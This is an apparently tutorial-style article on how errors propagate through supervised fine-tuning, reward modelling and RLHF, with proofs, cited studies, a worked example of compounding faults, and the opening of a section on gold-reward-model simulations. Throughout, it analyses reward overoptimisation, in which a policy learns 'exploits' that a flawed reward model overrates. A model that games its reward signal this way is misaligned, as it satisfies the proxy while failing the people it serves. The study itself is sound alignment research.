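# Compounding Error in Multi-Stage Alignment Pipelines: Supervised Fine-Tuning, Reward Modelling and Reinforcement Learning

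## The three training stages and what each passes to the next

A large language model is first trained to predict text, using a very large body of writing. It can then continue almost any passage, but it has no particular tendency to do what a user asks. Alignment training turns it into an assistant, usually in three stages: supervised fine-tuning on example answers, training a reward model on comparisons between answers, and reinforcement learning against that reward model. Each stage uses a model or data that an earlier stage produced, so a mistake in one stage can affect later ones, which may amplify it, leave it in place or remove it.

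*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned its GPT-3 model into InstructGPT with the help of about 40 contractors. Later pipelines are mostly variations on this method, so it is the one to learn first.

### One prompt through the pipeline

One of the sample prompts in the InstructGPT paper asks for five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for a career. (The real recipe used a different set of prompts at each stage, so sending one prompt through all three is a simplification.)

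In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a contractor writes a good answer and training makes that answer more probable. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for the answer, and $y_t$ for its $t$-th token, a token being a word or a piece of one. The model is a policy $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$: a rule, with adjustable weights $\theta$, that gives every possible answer a probability. SFT minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

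At each position, SFT raises the probability that the model gives to the contractor's next token, given the prompt and the contractor's earlier tokens. If the contractor padded the answer with an invented statistic about job satisfaction, the statistic gets the same weight in training as the good advice. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a language model for mathematics from the Chinese company DeepSeek, puts several training methods into one formula, in which a coefficient sets how strongly each method raises or lowers the log-probability of an answer's tokens. For SFT the coefficient is always 1.

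In the second stage the SFT model generates several new answers to the prompt, and contractors rank between four and nine of them, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score $r(x,y)$ that reproduces these rankings. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, under which a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Equal scores mean a coin toss; a lead of 1 means a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 2 means 88%. With $y_w$ for the answer that won and $y_l$ for the one that lost, the loss averages over all pairs:

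$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\right].$$

The preference labels are noisy, since OpenAI's contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Reward models predicted the choices of contractors whose labels were not in the training data about 70% of the time. If raters took the invented statistic for a sign of diligence, the reward model will score such statistics highly.

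The third stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) proper. The policy starts as a copy of an SFT model and generates an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy towards higher scores. The objective is

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta \,\mathrm{KL}\!\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{SFT}}\right).$$

The second term penalises the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the SFT model. The divergence is the average log ratio of an answer's probability under the policy to its probability under the SFT model, taken over answers sampled from the policy. It is measured in nats and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Ouyang and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.02.

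The penalty is there because the reward model's score is only a proxy reward for the quality that people actually want (the true reward). Past some point in training, the proxy may keep rising while the true reward falls, which is called overoptimisation. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization* that a policy that stays near the SFT model stays near the answers on which the reward model is accurate.

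OpenAI used proximal policy optimisation (PPO) for this stage. PPO compares each answer's reward with the reward predicted by another network, the value model, and makes answers that score higher than predicted more probable. It also clips the updates so that there is no added benefit to moving the policy far in a single step.

### What passes from stage to stage

After its own training, the SFT model is used in three ways. It generates the answers that raters compare, provides the starting weights for reinforcement learning, and serves as the fixed reference from which the KL penalty measures distance. The reward model scores the policy's answers in the third stage, and everything the policy learns about raters' preferences in that stage comes through those scores.

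| InstructGPT stage | Training prompts | Share of prompts written by contractors | Source of the answers | Training signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 12,725 | 89% | Contractors | The text of the answer |
| Reward model | 33,207 | 20% | Mostly supervised models | Contractors' rankings |
| Reinforcement learning | 31,144 | None | The policy in training | Reward-model score minus KL penalty |

InstructGPT's training differed slightly from the standard pipeline. Reinforcement learning started from, and was kept close to, a model from a separate supervised run with 10% pretraining text mixed in. The final InstructGPT models also kept training on pretraining text during the third stage. Many recipes start the reward model as a copy of the SFT model with a new output layer. OpenAI's final reward model instead started from a GPT-3 model fine-tuned on public language datasets, though Ouyang and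 colleagues found similar results from either starting point. This is mild evidence that the SFT model's weights matter less to the reward model than its answers do.

The reward model also influenced the earlier SFT stage. The SFT models began to overfit on validation loss after one pass over the data, but OpenAI trained them for 16 passes because reward-model scores and human ratings kept improving. OpenAI then chose the final SFT model by its reward-model score, so a fault in the reward model could affect which SFT model was used in the later stages.

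### The exact solution of the third stage

The KL-penalised objective has an exact best policy, and its form shows how the first two stages combine:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

$Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. To prove that $\pi^*$ maximises the objective, we solve the formula for the reward, which gives $r = \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{SFT}}) + \beta \log Z$, and substitute this into the objective, which becomes $\beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second is never positive and is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$.

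If the SFT model gives an answer zero probability, that probability therefore stays at zero whatever the reward, and a very rare answer needs a very large reward to become common. This makes it important that training has good coverage, which means that the answers used in it represent those that a later policy gives.

The other consequence is that reward errors go into an exponential. If the reward model overrates answers with invented statistics by just 0.1, its predicted chance that raters prefer such an answer in an otherwise even comparison rises only from 50% to 52.5%. With OpenAI's $\beta$ of 0.02, however, the same error multiplies the odds of such answers by $e^5$, or about 148, at the exact optimum. If they made up 10% of the SFT model's answers, they would make up about 94% of the new policy's, assuming all else scored equally. A finite training run may not get that far, and the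 pretraining term in InstructGPT changes the optimum somewhat. Still, a reward model's accuracy on pairs of answers is a poor guide to how much its errors will change the policy.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same formula to skip a stage. Rafailov and colleagues substituted the expression for $r$ into the Bradley-Terry model, where $Z$ cancels, and obtained a loss that trains the policy directly on the comparisons:

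$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right].$$

Training uses no separate reward model and no sampling, but it still uses the SFT model as its reference, and raters' mistakes still enter through the comparisons.

### How pipelines of 2025 and 2026 differ

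Newer pipelines often replace the learned reward model, at least for mathematics and code, with a verifiable reward, which is a score from an automatic checker. In *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), the reward is 1 if the final answer is equivalent to the known one and 0 otherwise. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey, describes SWE-RL, which scores a proposed software repair by comparing it with the one programmers made. These checkers remove the rater's errors but introduce others. A final-answer check ignores the reasoning that led to the answer, and a comparison with one known repair may give a low score to a different repair that works.

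The usual algorithm has changed too. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced, drops PPO's value model. It samples a group of answers to the same question (64 in DeepSeek's run) and gives answer $i$ the advantage

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)},$$

so an answer gains probability only by beating its siblings. If all 64 fail, every numerator is zero and the question contributes no reward signal at all. That makes pass@k a useful measure of what an SFT model hands on. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct, and a problem on which the model fails in every sample gives this kind of training nothing to reinforce.

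Some recipes also omit the KL penalty, including the one in *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), which trains models to use tools in mathematics. The exact solution above then no longer applies, and the SFT model influences training only through the starting weights and the answers that they make likely enough to sample.

A third change is to repeat the second and third stages, collecting comparisons on the newest policy's answers each time. Ouyang and colleagues noted this option, which is called iterated RLHF. The *DeepSeekMath* version retrains the reward model on fresh samples, mixes in 10% of older data, and resets the reference model to the current policy. This reset can let reward errors accumulate across rounds. If each round reached its exact optimum with the same $\beta$, the policy after two rounds would be proportional to $\pi_{\text{SFT}} \exp((r_1 + r_2)/\beta)$, where $r_1$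 and $r_2$ are the two rounds' rewards. An error that only the first reward model makes would stay in the sum unless the second offsets it, and an error common to both would count twice.

Other language models now produce much of the material that contractors once wrote, both example answers and judgments on pairs of answers. For the judgments, people may supply only a written rubric. Public preference datasets raise a related problem because their answers may come from a model that the developer does not have. For DPO, Rafailov and colleagues suggest first fine-tuning the reference model on the preferred answers, which narrows the gap between it and the unknown model that produced them.

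### Three distribution shifts

The pipeline has three distribution shifts, which are differences between the data a model is trained on and the data it is then used on.

During SFT, the model learns to predict each token from text that a person wrote, but in use it continues its own text. One odd token early in an answer can leave it in a context that no demonstration contained, and SFT never trained it to recover. Reinforcement learning trains on the model's own text, which is one reason to expect it to repair some SFT errors.

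The reward model learns mostly from the SFT model's answers, but then has to score a policy whose answers increasingly differ from them. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) points out that the reward model tends to be inaccurate on unfamiliar answers and that the policy will learn to produce exactly those answers. An experiment in *DeepSeekMath* suggests that old answers are less useful for training even when they are labelled correctly. The team fine-tuned a small model on its own correct solutions, using a rule to decide correctness. In one version the SFT model supplied all the solutions, and in the other the current policy did. The two performed about equally well early in training, but the version with fresh solutions did much better later.

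The last shift is from training prompts to users' prompts. As the table shows, it begins inside the pipeline, because contractors wrote nearly nine in ten of the SFT prompts and none of those for reinforcement learning. More than 96% of the data was in English. The standard of judgement also changed, since contractors put helpfulness first when labelling training data but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. Casper and colleagues count this kind of gap as a fundamental limitation, because a policy can fail on new inputs even if every reward during training was correct.

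### Compounding, addition and recovery

Determining whether two errors make each other worse requires a common scale, and the natural one is the loss in true reward. Suppose a fault in the SFT model lowers true reward by $a$ when the reward model is sound, and a fault in the reward model lowers it by $b$ when the SFT model is sound.

- Simple addition: together they cost $a + b$. An SFT model that is weak in French and a reward model that misjudges computer code do their damage on different prompts.
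- Compounding: together they cost more than $a + b$. An SFT model that sometimes invents statistics meets a reward model that overrates them, where either fault alone would have done little harm.
- Recovery: a later stage removes the effect of the earlier fault. An SFT model gets most long divisions wrong, a checker rewards the right ones, and the final policy divides as well as one with a clean start.

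Two faults can also do less harm together than the sum of their separate harms, for instance when both spoil the same answers. Telling these cases apart properly takes four training runs (with neither fault, with each fault alone, and with both), and few studies have all four. The same pair of errors can also look compounding or additive depending on the scale used, because in the exact solution the SFT probability and the reward term multiply, while their logarithms add.

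### Who raised the worry

In the research agenda *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) called it an important open question "whether errors accumulate" or whether training can dampen them. They were discussing a more ambitious scheme, in which one trained agent helps a person judge the next. They also claimed that distribution shift is worse for the reward model than for the policy, because further training can sometimes rescue a policy if the reward model is intact. This claim applies directly to the ordinary pipeline. They illustrated reward model failure with Atari games, in which an agent trained against a frozen reward model scored ever higher by that model's measure while its real game score collapsed.

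Casper and colleagues described how errors could build up over rounds. Features that the reward model scores too high become more common in the answers raters see, and features it scores too low disappear. Once the policy stops producing the alternatives, raters can't correct the mistake. Casper and colleagues still classed the problem as tractable, meaning that better practice within RLHF could solve it.

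In *The Alignment Ceiling* (2023), Lambert and Calandra called the general problem objective mismatch. The term comes from model-based reinforcement learning, where an agent learns a model of its environment and then plans with it, and where the most accurate model does not always lead to the best behaviour. They argue that in RLHF the reward model's training, the policy's training and the final evaluation are numerically decoupled. The reward model is trained to agree with raters, the policy is trained to increase reward, and the evaluation measures something else, yet engineers commonly assume that the model is improving as long as reward is rising. Their example is a Llama 2 chat model from Meta that refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process. This is a position paper, and the refusal could have several causes. The example shows that a finished model can misbehave even when every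 stage does well by its own measure, but it can't show which stage was at fault, or whether two faults together did more harm than the sum of their separate effects.

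## Mathematical results on how errors grow from stage to stage

A proof can assume that all stages but one work perfectly and set the size of the error in the remaining stage. This separates the stages in a way that isn't possible with a finished model, but real models may not meet the proof's assumptions.

The oldest of these results are about imitation, which includes SFT. They come from work on games and robots and describe errors that grow within a single answer.

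### Imitation errors over the length of an answer

In imitation learning, a learner tries to act as an expert does in a series of situations. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, trains the learner to predict the expert's action in each situation the expert met. Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, show that SFT is behaviour cloning, with the text so far as the situation and the next token as the action. The model is trained to continue text written by people, but when generating it must continue its own text. This shift is usually called exposure bias.

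Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the mistakes of such a learner can compound. Suppose the learner departs from the expert's action with probability $\varepsilon$, averaged over the situations that the expert meets, and each of $T$ steps costs between 0 and 1. Then

$$\text{cost of learner} \;\le\; \text{cost of expert} + T^2\varepsilon.$$

One factor of $T$ arises because each of the $T$ steps is a chance to make a mistake. The other arises because $\varepsilon$ measures the learner's error rate only in situations the expert encounters. After a mistake, the learner may reach a situation the expert never encountered, where the assumptions don't limit its error rate. The proof therefore has to allow for mistakes at every remaining step, which can be up to $T$ steps.

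In an answer of 1,000 tokens with an error rate of 0.001, a model that recovered immediately from every slip would produce one wrong token on average. The bound permits 1,000, the whole answer. If slips are equally likely at every token and the model never recovers, 63% of answers contain a slip and the average answer has about 368 wrong tokens. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, quote a formula that fits a milder case, where a second slip can undo the first, and gives an average of about 284 wrong tokens.

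The total reaches the full 1,000 only if the errors fall in the worst possible place. A model that always gets the first token wrong, but would make no later mistakes on the expert's text, also has an average error rate of 0.001. So the error rate on demonstrations determines the damage only to within a factor of a thousand.

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. It begins with ordinary demonstrations. The learner then acts by itself, the expert records what they would have done in each situation that the learner reached, and the learner retrains on all the data so far. After several rounds the training data contain the kinds of trouble the learner gets itself into. If $\varepsilon$ is now the error rate on the learner's own situations, the extra cost is at most

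$$u\,T\varepsilon,$$

where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards.

With the same numbers as before, the extra cost is at most 1 if $u = 1$ and at most 20 if $u = 20$. A misspelt word in an essay has a small $u$. A wrong sign early in a long calculation may have a $u$ close to 1,000 if the expert has to build on it, and then DAgger's guarantee is no better than the quadratic one. Training on the learner's own situations therefore reduces the growth from quadratic to linear only where recovery is possible.

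DAgger also requires a lot of expert labelling. The number of rounds in the guarantee grows roughly in proportion to $uT$, and in each round the expert must label whatever the learner did. For an assistant, contractors would have to continue the model's half-finished answers with its mistakes left in. Reinforcement learning also trains on the model's own text, but it uses a score instead of the expert's correction, so it protects the model from compounding errors only to the extent that the score is accurate.

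Arora and colleagues measured how close a language model's accumulated error comes to the quadratic worst case. They tested the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2, using another GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text as the expert. The model continued 20,000 prompts of 50 tokens each, up to a length of 512 tokens. Accumulated error grew almost quadratically with length.

The error curve had the predicted shape, but its coefficient was very small. The model made 61% more errors than it would have without accumulation when it always chose the most likely token, and 39% more when it sampled from its own distribution. If errors had grown at the full $T^2\varepsilon$ rate, the increase would have been about 51,000% over 512 tokens. GPT-2 is a weak model by current standards, so these percentages may not carry over to newer models.

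### When length does not matter

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, reached a much more optimistic result for behaviour cloning. They measure error over whole answers instead of single tokens. The argument is shortest for an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation. Let $\rho$ be the probability that learner and expert disagree anywhere in the answer. Up to their first disagreement the two have produced the same text, so the disagreement happens in a situation that both of them reach. It follows that $\rho$ is the same whether one computes it on the expert's answers or on the learner's, and the distribution shift behind the $T^2$ bound drops out. If the total reward for an answer lies between 0 and $R$, a disagreement costs at most $R$. With $J$ for average total reward,

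$$J(\text{expert}) - J(\text{learner}) \;\le\; R\,\rho.$$

This formula contains no $T$, but length can still affect the result through $\rho$. If slips at a rate of 0.001 are spread evenly over 1,000 tokens, $\rho$ is 0.63. The loss could then be as much as 0.63 for an answer marked out of 1, or 632 for one that can earn up to one mark per token. If $R = T$ and $\rho$ is as large as $T\varepsilon$, the formula gives $T^2\varepsilon$ again, so the two results are consistent.

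What Foster and colleagues add is a proof about how small training makes the whole-answer error. The logarithmic loss used in SFT sums over tokens to the log-probability of the entire answer, so minimising it fits the distribution of entire answers. With $n$ demonstrations and a set $\Pi$ of policies that the model could learn, they prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$J(\text{expert}) - J(\text{learner}) \;\le\; 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

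The term $\log|\Pi|$ measures how rich the set of policies is. It need not grow with answer length when the same weights handle every position, as they do in a transformer. Suppose an answer has 1,000 tokens and there are enough demonstrations to bring $\rho$ down to 0.001. The loss is then at most 0.001 with a single mark and at most 1 with a mark per token. This requires a per-token error rate of about one in a million, but under the theorem's assumptions, the number of demonstrations needed to reach it does not depend on the answer's length.

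Ross and Bagnell assume only an error rate on situations the expert encounters and a cost per step between 0 and 1. Foster and colleagues assume a bounded total reward, the logarithmic loss, and realisability, meaning that some setting of the model's weights reproduces the expert exactly. They also show that, under these assumptions, DAgger-style access to the expert can't improve the guarantee in general, even when mistakes are easy to recover from. Such access can still help when the learner needs a separate policy for each step.

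Human writers don't always give the same answer to the same prompt. For an expert who acts partly at random, Foster and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee, in which the loss shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ instead of $1/n$. Halving the loss then takes four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many. If the total reward is bounded, the guarantee still has no explicit dependence on length. If the reward is up to one per token, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with the square of the length, the same quadratic growth that earlier results found in the error.

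In one set of experiments, models trained to imitate a simulated walking robot or an Atari player did about as well, relative to the expert, on long tasks as on short ones. Transformers that generated text showed a similar but less clear pattern.

For SFT, the weakest assumption seems to be realisability, which requires the set of policies to contain the expert. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) shows that without it, next-token prediction with the logarithmic loss gets worse as answers get longer. The assumption probably fails when a small model imitates a much more capable writer.

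Recent papers don't always distinguish the two cases. In a position paper, *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority*, Shen, Qin and colleagues (2026) cite Foster and colleagues in support of an error bound that grows faster than length, but Foster and colleagues' main theorem is close to the opposite. Shen and colleagues are still right that SFT gives a model no practice in recovering from its own mistakes.

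Reinforcement learning does not automatically provide that practice. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained language models on operations such as inserting a number into a list, using an exact checker so that the reward contained no errors. Models that practised single operations usually got better at them but improved little on chains of operations, where one early mistake can corrupt everything after it. Models that practised whole chains improved on the chains and largely kept or improved their skill at single operations. On tasks that branch and merge, models trained on single steps kept near-maximum scores on those steps but fell to almost zero on longer versions of the full task. He and colleagues attribute the gap to compounding mistakes and to intermediate states that single-step training does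 not cover.

### From reward error to policy error

With a learned reward model the judge can be wrong as well. Write $r$ for the reward model's score, $r^*$ for the true reward and $e = r - r^*$ for the error, which is positive when the reward model overrates an answer. Let $J(\pi)$ be the average true reward of a policy and $\hat J(\pi)$ its average score. If $\pi^*$ is the best policy and $\hat\pi$ is the one that training produced, then adding and subtracting the two average scores gives

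$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;=\; \underbrace{-\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[e]}_{\text{reward error on the best policy's answers}} \;+\; \underbrace{\hat J(\pi^*) - \hat J(\hat\pi)}_{\text{optimisation error}} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[e]}_{\text{reward error on the learned policy's answers}}.$$

This identity holds without assumptions. Both $J$ and $\hat J$ can include a KL penalty, because the penalty is the same in each and cancels from the two reward errors.

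Reward model errors on the best policy's answers do harm when those answers are scored too low, because training then gives too little reward for moving towards them. The optimisation error is the best policy's score under the reward model minus the learned policy's score. It is often negative, since the learned policy may well score higher than the best policy.

The reward model's error on the learned policy's answers is the most likely to grow during training. Among answers of equal quality, reinforcement learning favours those that the reward model overrates. So even if the reward model's errors average zero on the SFT model's answers, they will tend to average above zero on the new policy's answers. A stronger optimiser reaches a higher score, but whenever this average overrating rises, the gain in true reward is smaller than the gain in score.

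The next step is to bound the errors using something a developer could measure, namely the reward model's error on answers like those in its training data. Let $w = \pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)$ be the ratio of an answer's probability under some policy $\pi$ to its probability under the SFT model. An average over the policy's answers is the same as an average over the SFT model's answers with $w$ as the weight. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, by which the average of a product is at most the square root of the product of the average squares, then gives

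$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[e]\big| \;=\; \big|\mathbb{E}_{\text{SFT}}[w\,e]\big| \;\le\; \sqrt{C \times \mathbb{E}_{\text{SFT}}[e^2]}, \qquad C = \mathbb{E}_{\text{SFT}}[w^2].$$

$C$ is a coverage coefficient. *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines it equivalently as the average of $w$ over the new policy's answers. It equals 1 when the new policy is identical to the SFT model. It equals 100 when the new policy gives only answers that together made up 1% of the SFT model's output and keeps their relative proportions.

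Suppose the mean squared error on SFT answers is 0.01. The average error under the new policy is then at most 0.1 when $C = 1$ and at most 1.0 when $C = 100$. If true rewards run from 0 to 1, an average error of 1.0 is as large as the largest possible gap between two answers. The bound multiplies the reward model's error by the policy's distance from the SFT model, so a given reward error can do more damage the further the policy moves. This is a reason to expect errors to compound, but an upper bound doesn't prove that actual losses multiply.

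Under the Bradley-Terry model only differences between scores matter, so training fixes the scores for each prompt only up to a constant. A reward model that overrates every answer to a prompt by 5 has a squared error of 25 but still ranks the answers perfectly. The constant cancels from the three-way split because both policies answer the same prompts. Before measuring the squared error, one can therefore shift the scores so that the average error on the SFT model's answers is zero for each prompt. This shift improves the bound slightly by replacing $C$ with $C-1$. The bound is then zero when the policy has not moved from the SFT model, and still about 1.0 at $C = 100$.

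The KL penalty bounds $C$. Huang and colleagues note that if scores lie between 0 and $R$, the log of $w$ is at most $R/\beta$ at the exact optimum of the penalised objective, so $C$ is at most $e^{R/\beta}$. For scores from 0 to 1, this bound is about 7.4 at $\beta = 0.5$. With InstructGPT's $\beta$ of 0.02, it would be $e^{50}$, a 22-digit number, which is too large for the guarantee to be useful.

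Huang and colleagues also prove that a policy which scores nearly as well as the best one on the penalised objective must cover the best policy's answers reasonably well. This can fail without a penalty. In their counterexample, one answer is best and several others are only slightly worse. A policy that always gives one of the slightly worse answers is nearly optimal, but its data contain nothing about the best answer, so $C$ is infinite. The theorem is encouraging for iterated RLHF because it suggests that comparisons of a good policy's answers are useful for finding a better one. However, the constant in the theorem also grows exponentially in $1/\beta$, so the theorem gives little assurance when the penalty is weak.

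### Reward errors that more data cannot fix

In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) argue that collecting more comparisons generally won't drive the reward model's error to zero or make $C$ irrelevant. They assume the reward model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its weights reproduces human judgement exactly. Training can then only find an approximation, and which approximation is best depends on the answers in the data.

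With unlimited comparisons of the SFT model's answers, the reward model converges to the weights that work best on those answers. Reinforcement learning then changes the policy's answers, and a different set of weights would usually be best for the new ones. Keeping the old weights introduces an error into the direction of the policy updates, so training may fail to reach the best policy even with unlimited comparisons and unlimited reinforcement learning.

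An invented example shows how bad this can get. Suppose an answer's quality depends only on its length $\ell$, in hundreds of words, and the true reward is $2\ell - \ell^2$, so the ideal length is 100 words. The SFT model's answers are spread evenly between 0 and 100 words, and the reward model is a straight line in $\ell$. The best line by least squares is $\ell + 1/6$. It fits well, with a mean squared error of 0.006, and more data of the same kind will only confirm it. A policy that maximises this score will write longer and longer answers. Going from 100 to 200 words raises the score by 1 and lowers the true reward by 1. If the answers had instead been spread evenly between 100 and 200 words, the best line would have sloped downwards.

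The argument depends on misspecification. If the reward model could represent human judgement exactly, and the SFT model gave every answer some probability, unlimited data would in principle correct the score for every answer. The proof does not quantify the damage, and how much misspecification matters for a very large reward model is an empirical question. As a remedy, Ackermann and colleagues propose importance weighting, which reweights the old comparisons by their probability under the current policy.

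Fluri and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, show that low training error does not guarantee low regret, the gap in true reward between the best policy and the learned one. For example, suppose one in 10,000 of the SFT model's answers is worthless, and the reward model overrates such answers by 10 points and scores all others correctly. The mean squared error is 100 divided by 10,000, or 0.01. At $\beta = 0.5$, the overrating multiplies the odds of a worthless answer by $e^{20}$, or about 485 million. Even if all the other answers have a true reward of 1, the maximum, worthless answers will outnumber them by more than 6,000 to 1 at the exact optimum. $C$ is then about 10,000, so the coverage bound is $\sqrt{10{,}000 \times 0.01} = 10$ points, almost exactly the reward model's actual average error at that optimum.

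The dangerous errors are the ones that are rare but large. A developer who tests the reward model on a few thousand new answers from the SFT model might never see one.

### A worked example of compounding

The numbers in this example are invented. The calculation uses the exact solution of the penalised objective, so imperfect optimisation adds no error. For one prompt, the SFT model can give good answers, passable answers, and exploits, which are bad answers that may fool a reward model. Their true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0, and the SFT model gives them with probabilities 0.30, 0.69 and 0.01, for an average true reward of 0.645.

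The SFT model and the reward model can each be faulty. A faulty SFT model produces exploits with probability 0.05 and passable answers with probability 0.65. A faulty reward model scores everything correctly except exploits, which it scores at 2 instead of 0. With $\beta = 0.5$, the four combinations give the following results.

| Fault | Exploits before RL | Exploits after RL | True reward after RL | Loss |
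|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0.2% | 0.769 | |
| SFT model only | 5% | 1.2% | 0.769 | 0.0004 |
| Reward model only | 1% | 11.8% | 0.680 | 0.089 |
| Both | 5% | 40.7% | 0.462 | 0.307 |

The losses from each fault alone add up to 0.089, but the two faults together cause a loss of 0.307, more than three times as much, so they compound. The faulty SFT model makes exploits five times as common at the start, and the faulty reward model multiplies their weight by $e^4$, or about 55. With both faults, exploits have about 273 times the weight they should.

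Before reinforcement learning, the same SFT fault lowers the average true reward by 0.020, from 0.645 to 0.625. Reinforcement learning with a correct reward model recovers nearly all of that loss. Whether the fault is harmless or disastrous here depends entirely on the reward model, so it can't be determined by testing the SFT model alone.

The three-way split shows the sources of the 0.089 loss from reward error alone. The reward error on the best policy's answers contributes almost nothing (−0.005). The optimisation error is −0.142, because the learned policy gets a much higher score than the best policy. But the learned policy's answers are overrated by 0.235 on average, which more than cancels that gain. The coverage bound on this overrating is 0.309, which is fairly close in this case. The reward model also looks good by the usual test, putting fewer than 2% of random pairs of SFT answers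 in the wrong order.

The strength of the KL penalty matters as much as the faults. With the reward error alone, the true reward is 0.683 under a strong penalty of $\beta = 1$, 0.680 at $\beta = 0.5$, and only 0.369 under a weak penalty of $\beta = 0.25$. The last figure is below the 0.645 that the SFT model had before any reinforcement learning, whereas a policy trained against the correct reward model at $\beta = 0.25$ would have reached 0.881. Weakening the penalty therefore helps when the reward model is accurate but leads to overoptimisation when it is inaccurate.

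Compounding becomes weak again when one fault is enough to ruin the policy. At $\beta = 0.125$, the reward error alone leaves a true reward of 0.010, and the SFT fault can only lower this to 0.002. The quality of the SFT model would therefore make almost no difference in an experiment that optimised this hard, but a very large difference at $\beta = 0.5$.

### How far the bounds apply to real models

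The worked example was small enough to solve exactly, but for a real model there are only bounds, most of which describe the worst case. If the reward model's errors are unrelated to the features that training favours, they can average out without harming the policy, even when $C$ is very large. The bounds also leave out details of a real run, where training stops early and the policy may never find the rare answers that the exact solution would favour.

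Coverage is very hard to measure. The ratio $w$ for an answer is the product of the ratios for its tokens. If the new policy gives each of 1,000 tokens 1.05 times the probability that the SFT model gave it, the ratio for the whole answer is about $10^{21}$. Rare answers with huge ratios dominate the average, and a sample of ordinary size will usually miss them.

Developers do track the KL divergence, which gives a lower bound on $C$ because $\log C$ can't be smaller than the divergence. At a divergence of 10 nats, $C$ is at least 22,000. With a mean squared error of 0.01, the upper bound on the average reward error is then at least about 15, which is useless if true rewards lie between 0 and 1.

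Part of the problem is that $C$ counts every change in the policy's wording, including changes that don't affect anyone's judgement. A policy that swapped some words for synonyms could have an extremely large $C$ and the same true reward. The worked example avoids this by sorting answers into three kinds. The rarest kind makes up at least 1% of the SFT model's answers, so $C$ can't exceed 100, and at $\beta = 0.5$ it stays below 4. Doing the same for a real model would require knowing in advance which differences between answers matter to people and to the reward model, and exploits are mostly differences that nobody thought of.

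Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, make a related criticism of earlier theory. Its guarantees require the comparison data to cover all the features that the reward depends on, which they argue rarely happens when there are many such features. They assume a weaker kind of coverage and prove that the shortfall from training on $n$ prompts shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. But they also assume that the true reward is available for every answer the policy gives in training, which is closer to training with a perfect checker than to RLHF. Their setup therefore has no learned reward model, and their theorem does not address how a reward model's errors pass into the policy.

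## Simulations that replace human raters with a larger reward model

The error bounds depend on the true reward of a policy's answers, which a developer can only estimate by asking people. A reliable estimate of the average reward takes many judgements, and tracking it over a training run means repeating the estimate many times. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the need for these judgements by replacing the raters with a large "gold" reward model. Within the simulation, the gold model's score is the true reward by definition, and a computer can calculate it for any answer.

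### The design

A simulation has five steps.

1. The SFT model generates pairs of answers to a set of prompts.
2. The gold model scores both answers in each pair, and the higher score decides which one counts as preferred. The gold model stays fixed from start to finish.
3. A smaller reward model, the proxy, learns from these comparisons. Its training data contain the choices but not the gold scores, just as human data contain choices without scores.
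4. The policy trains against the proxy alone.
5. At intervals, the researchers score the policy's answers with both models and plot the two averages against the KL divergence from the SFT model.

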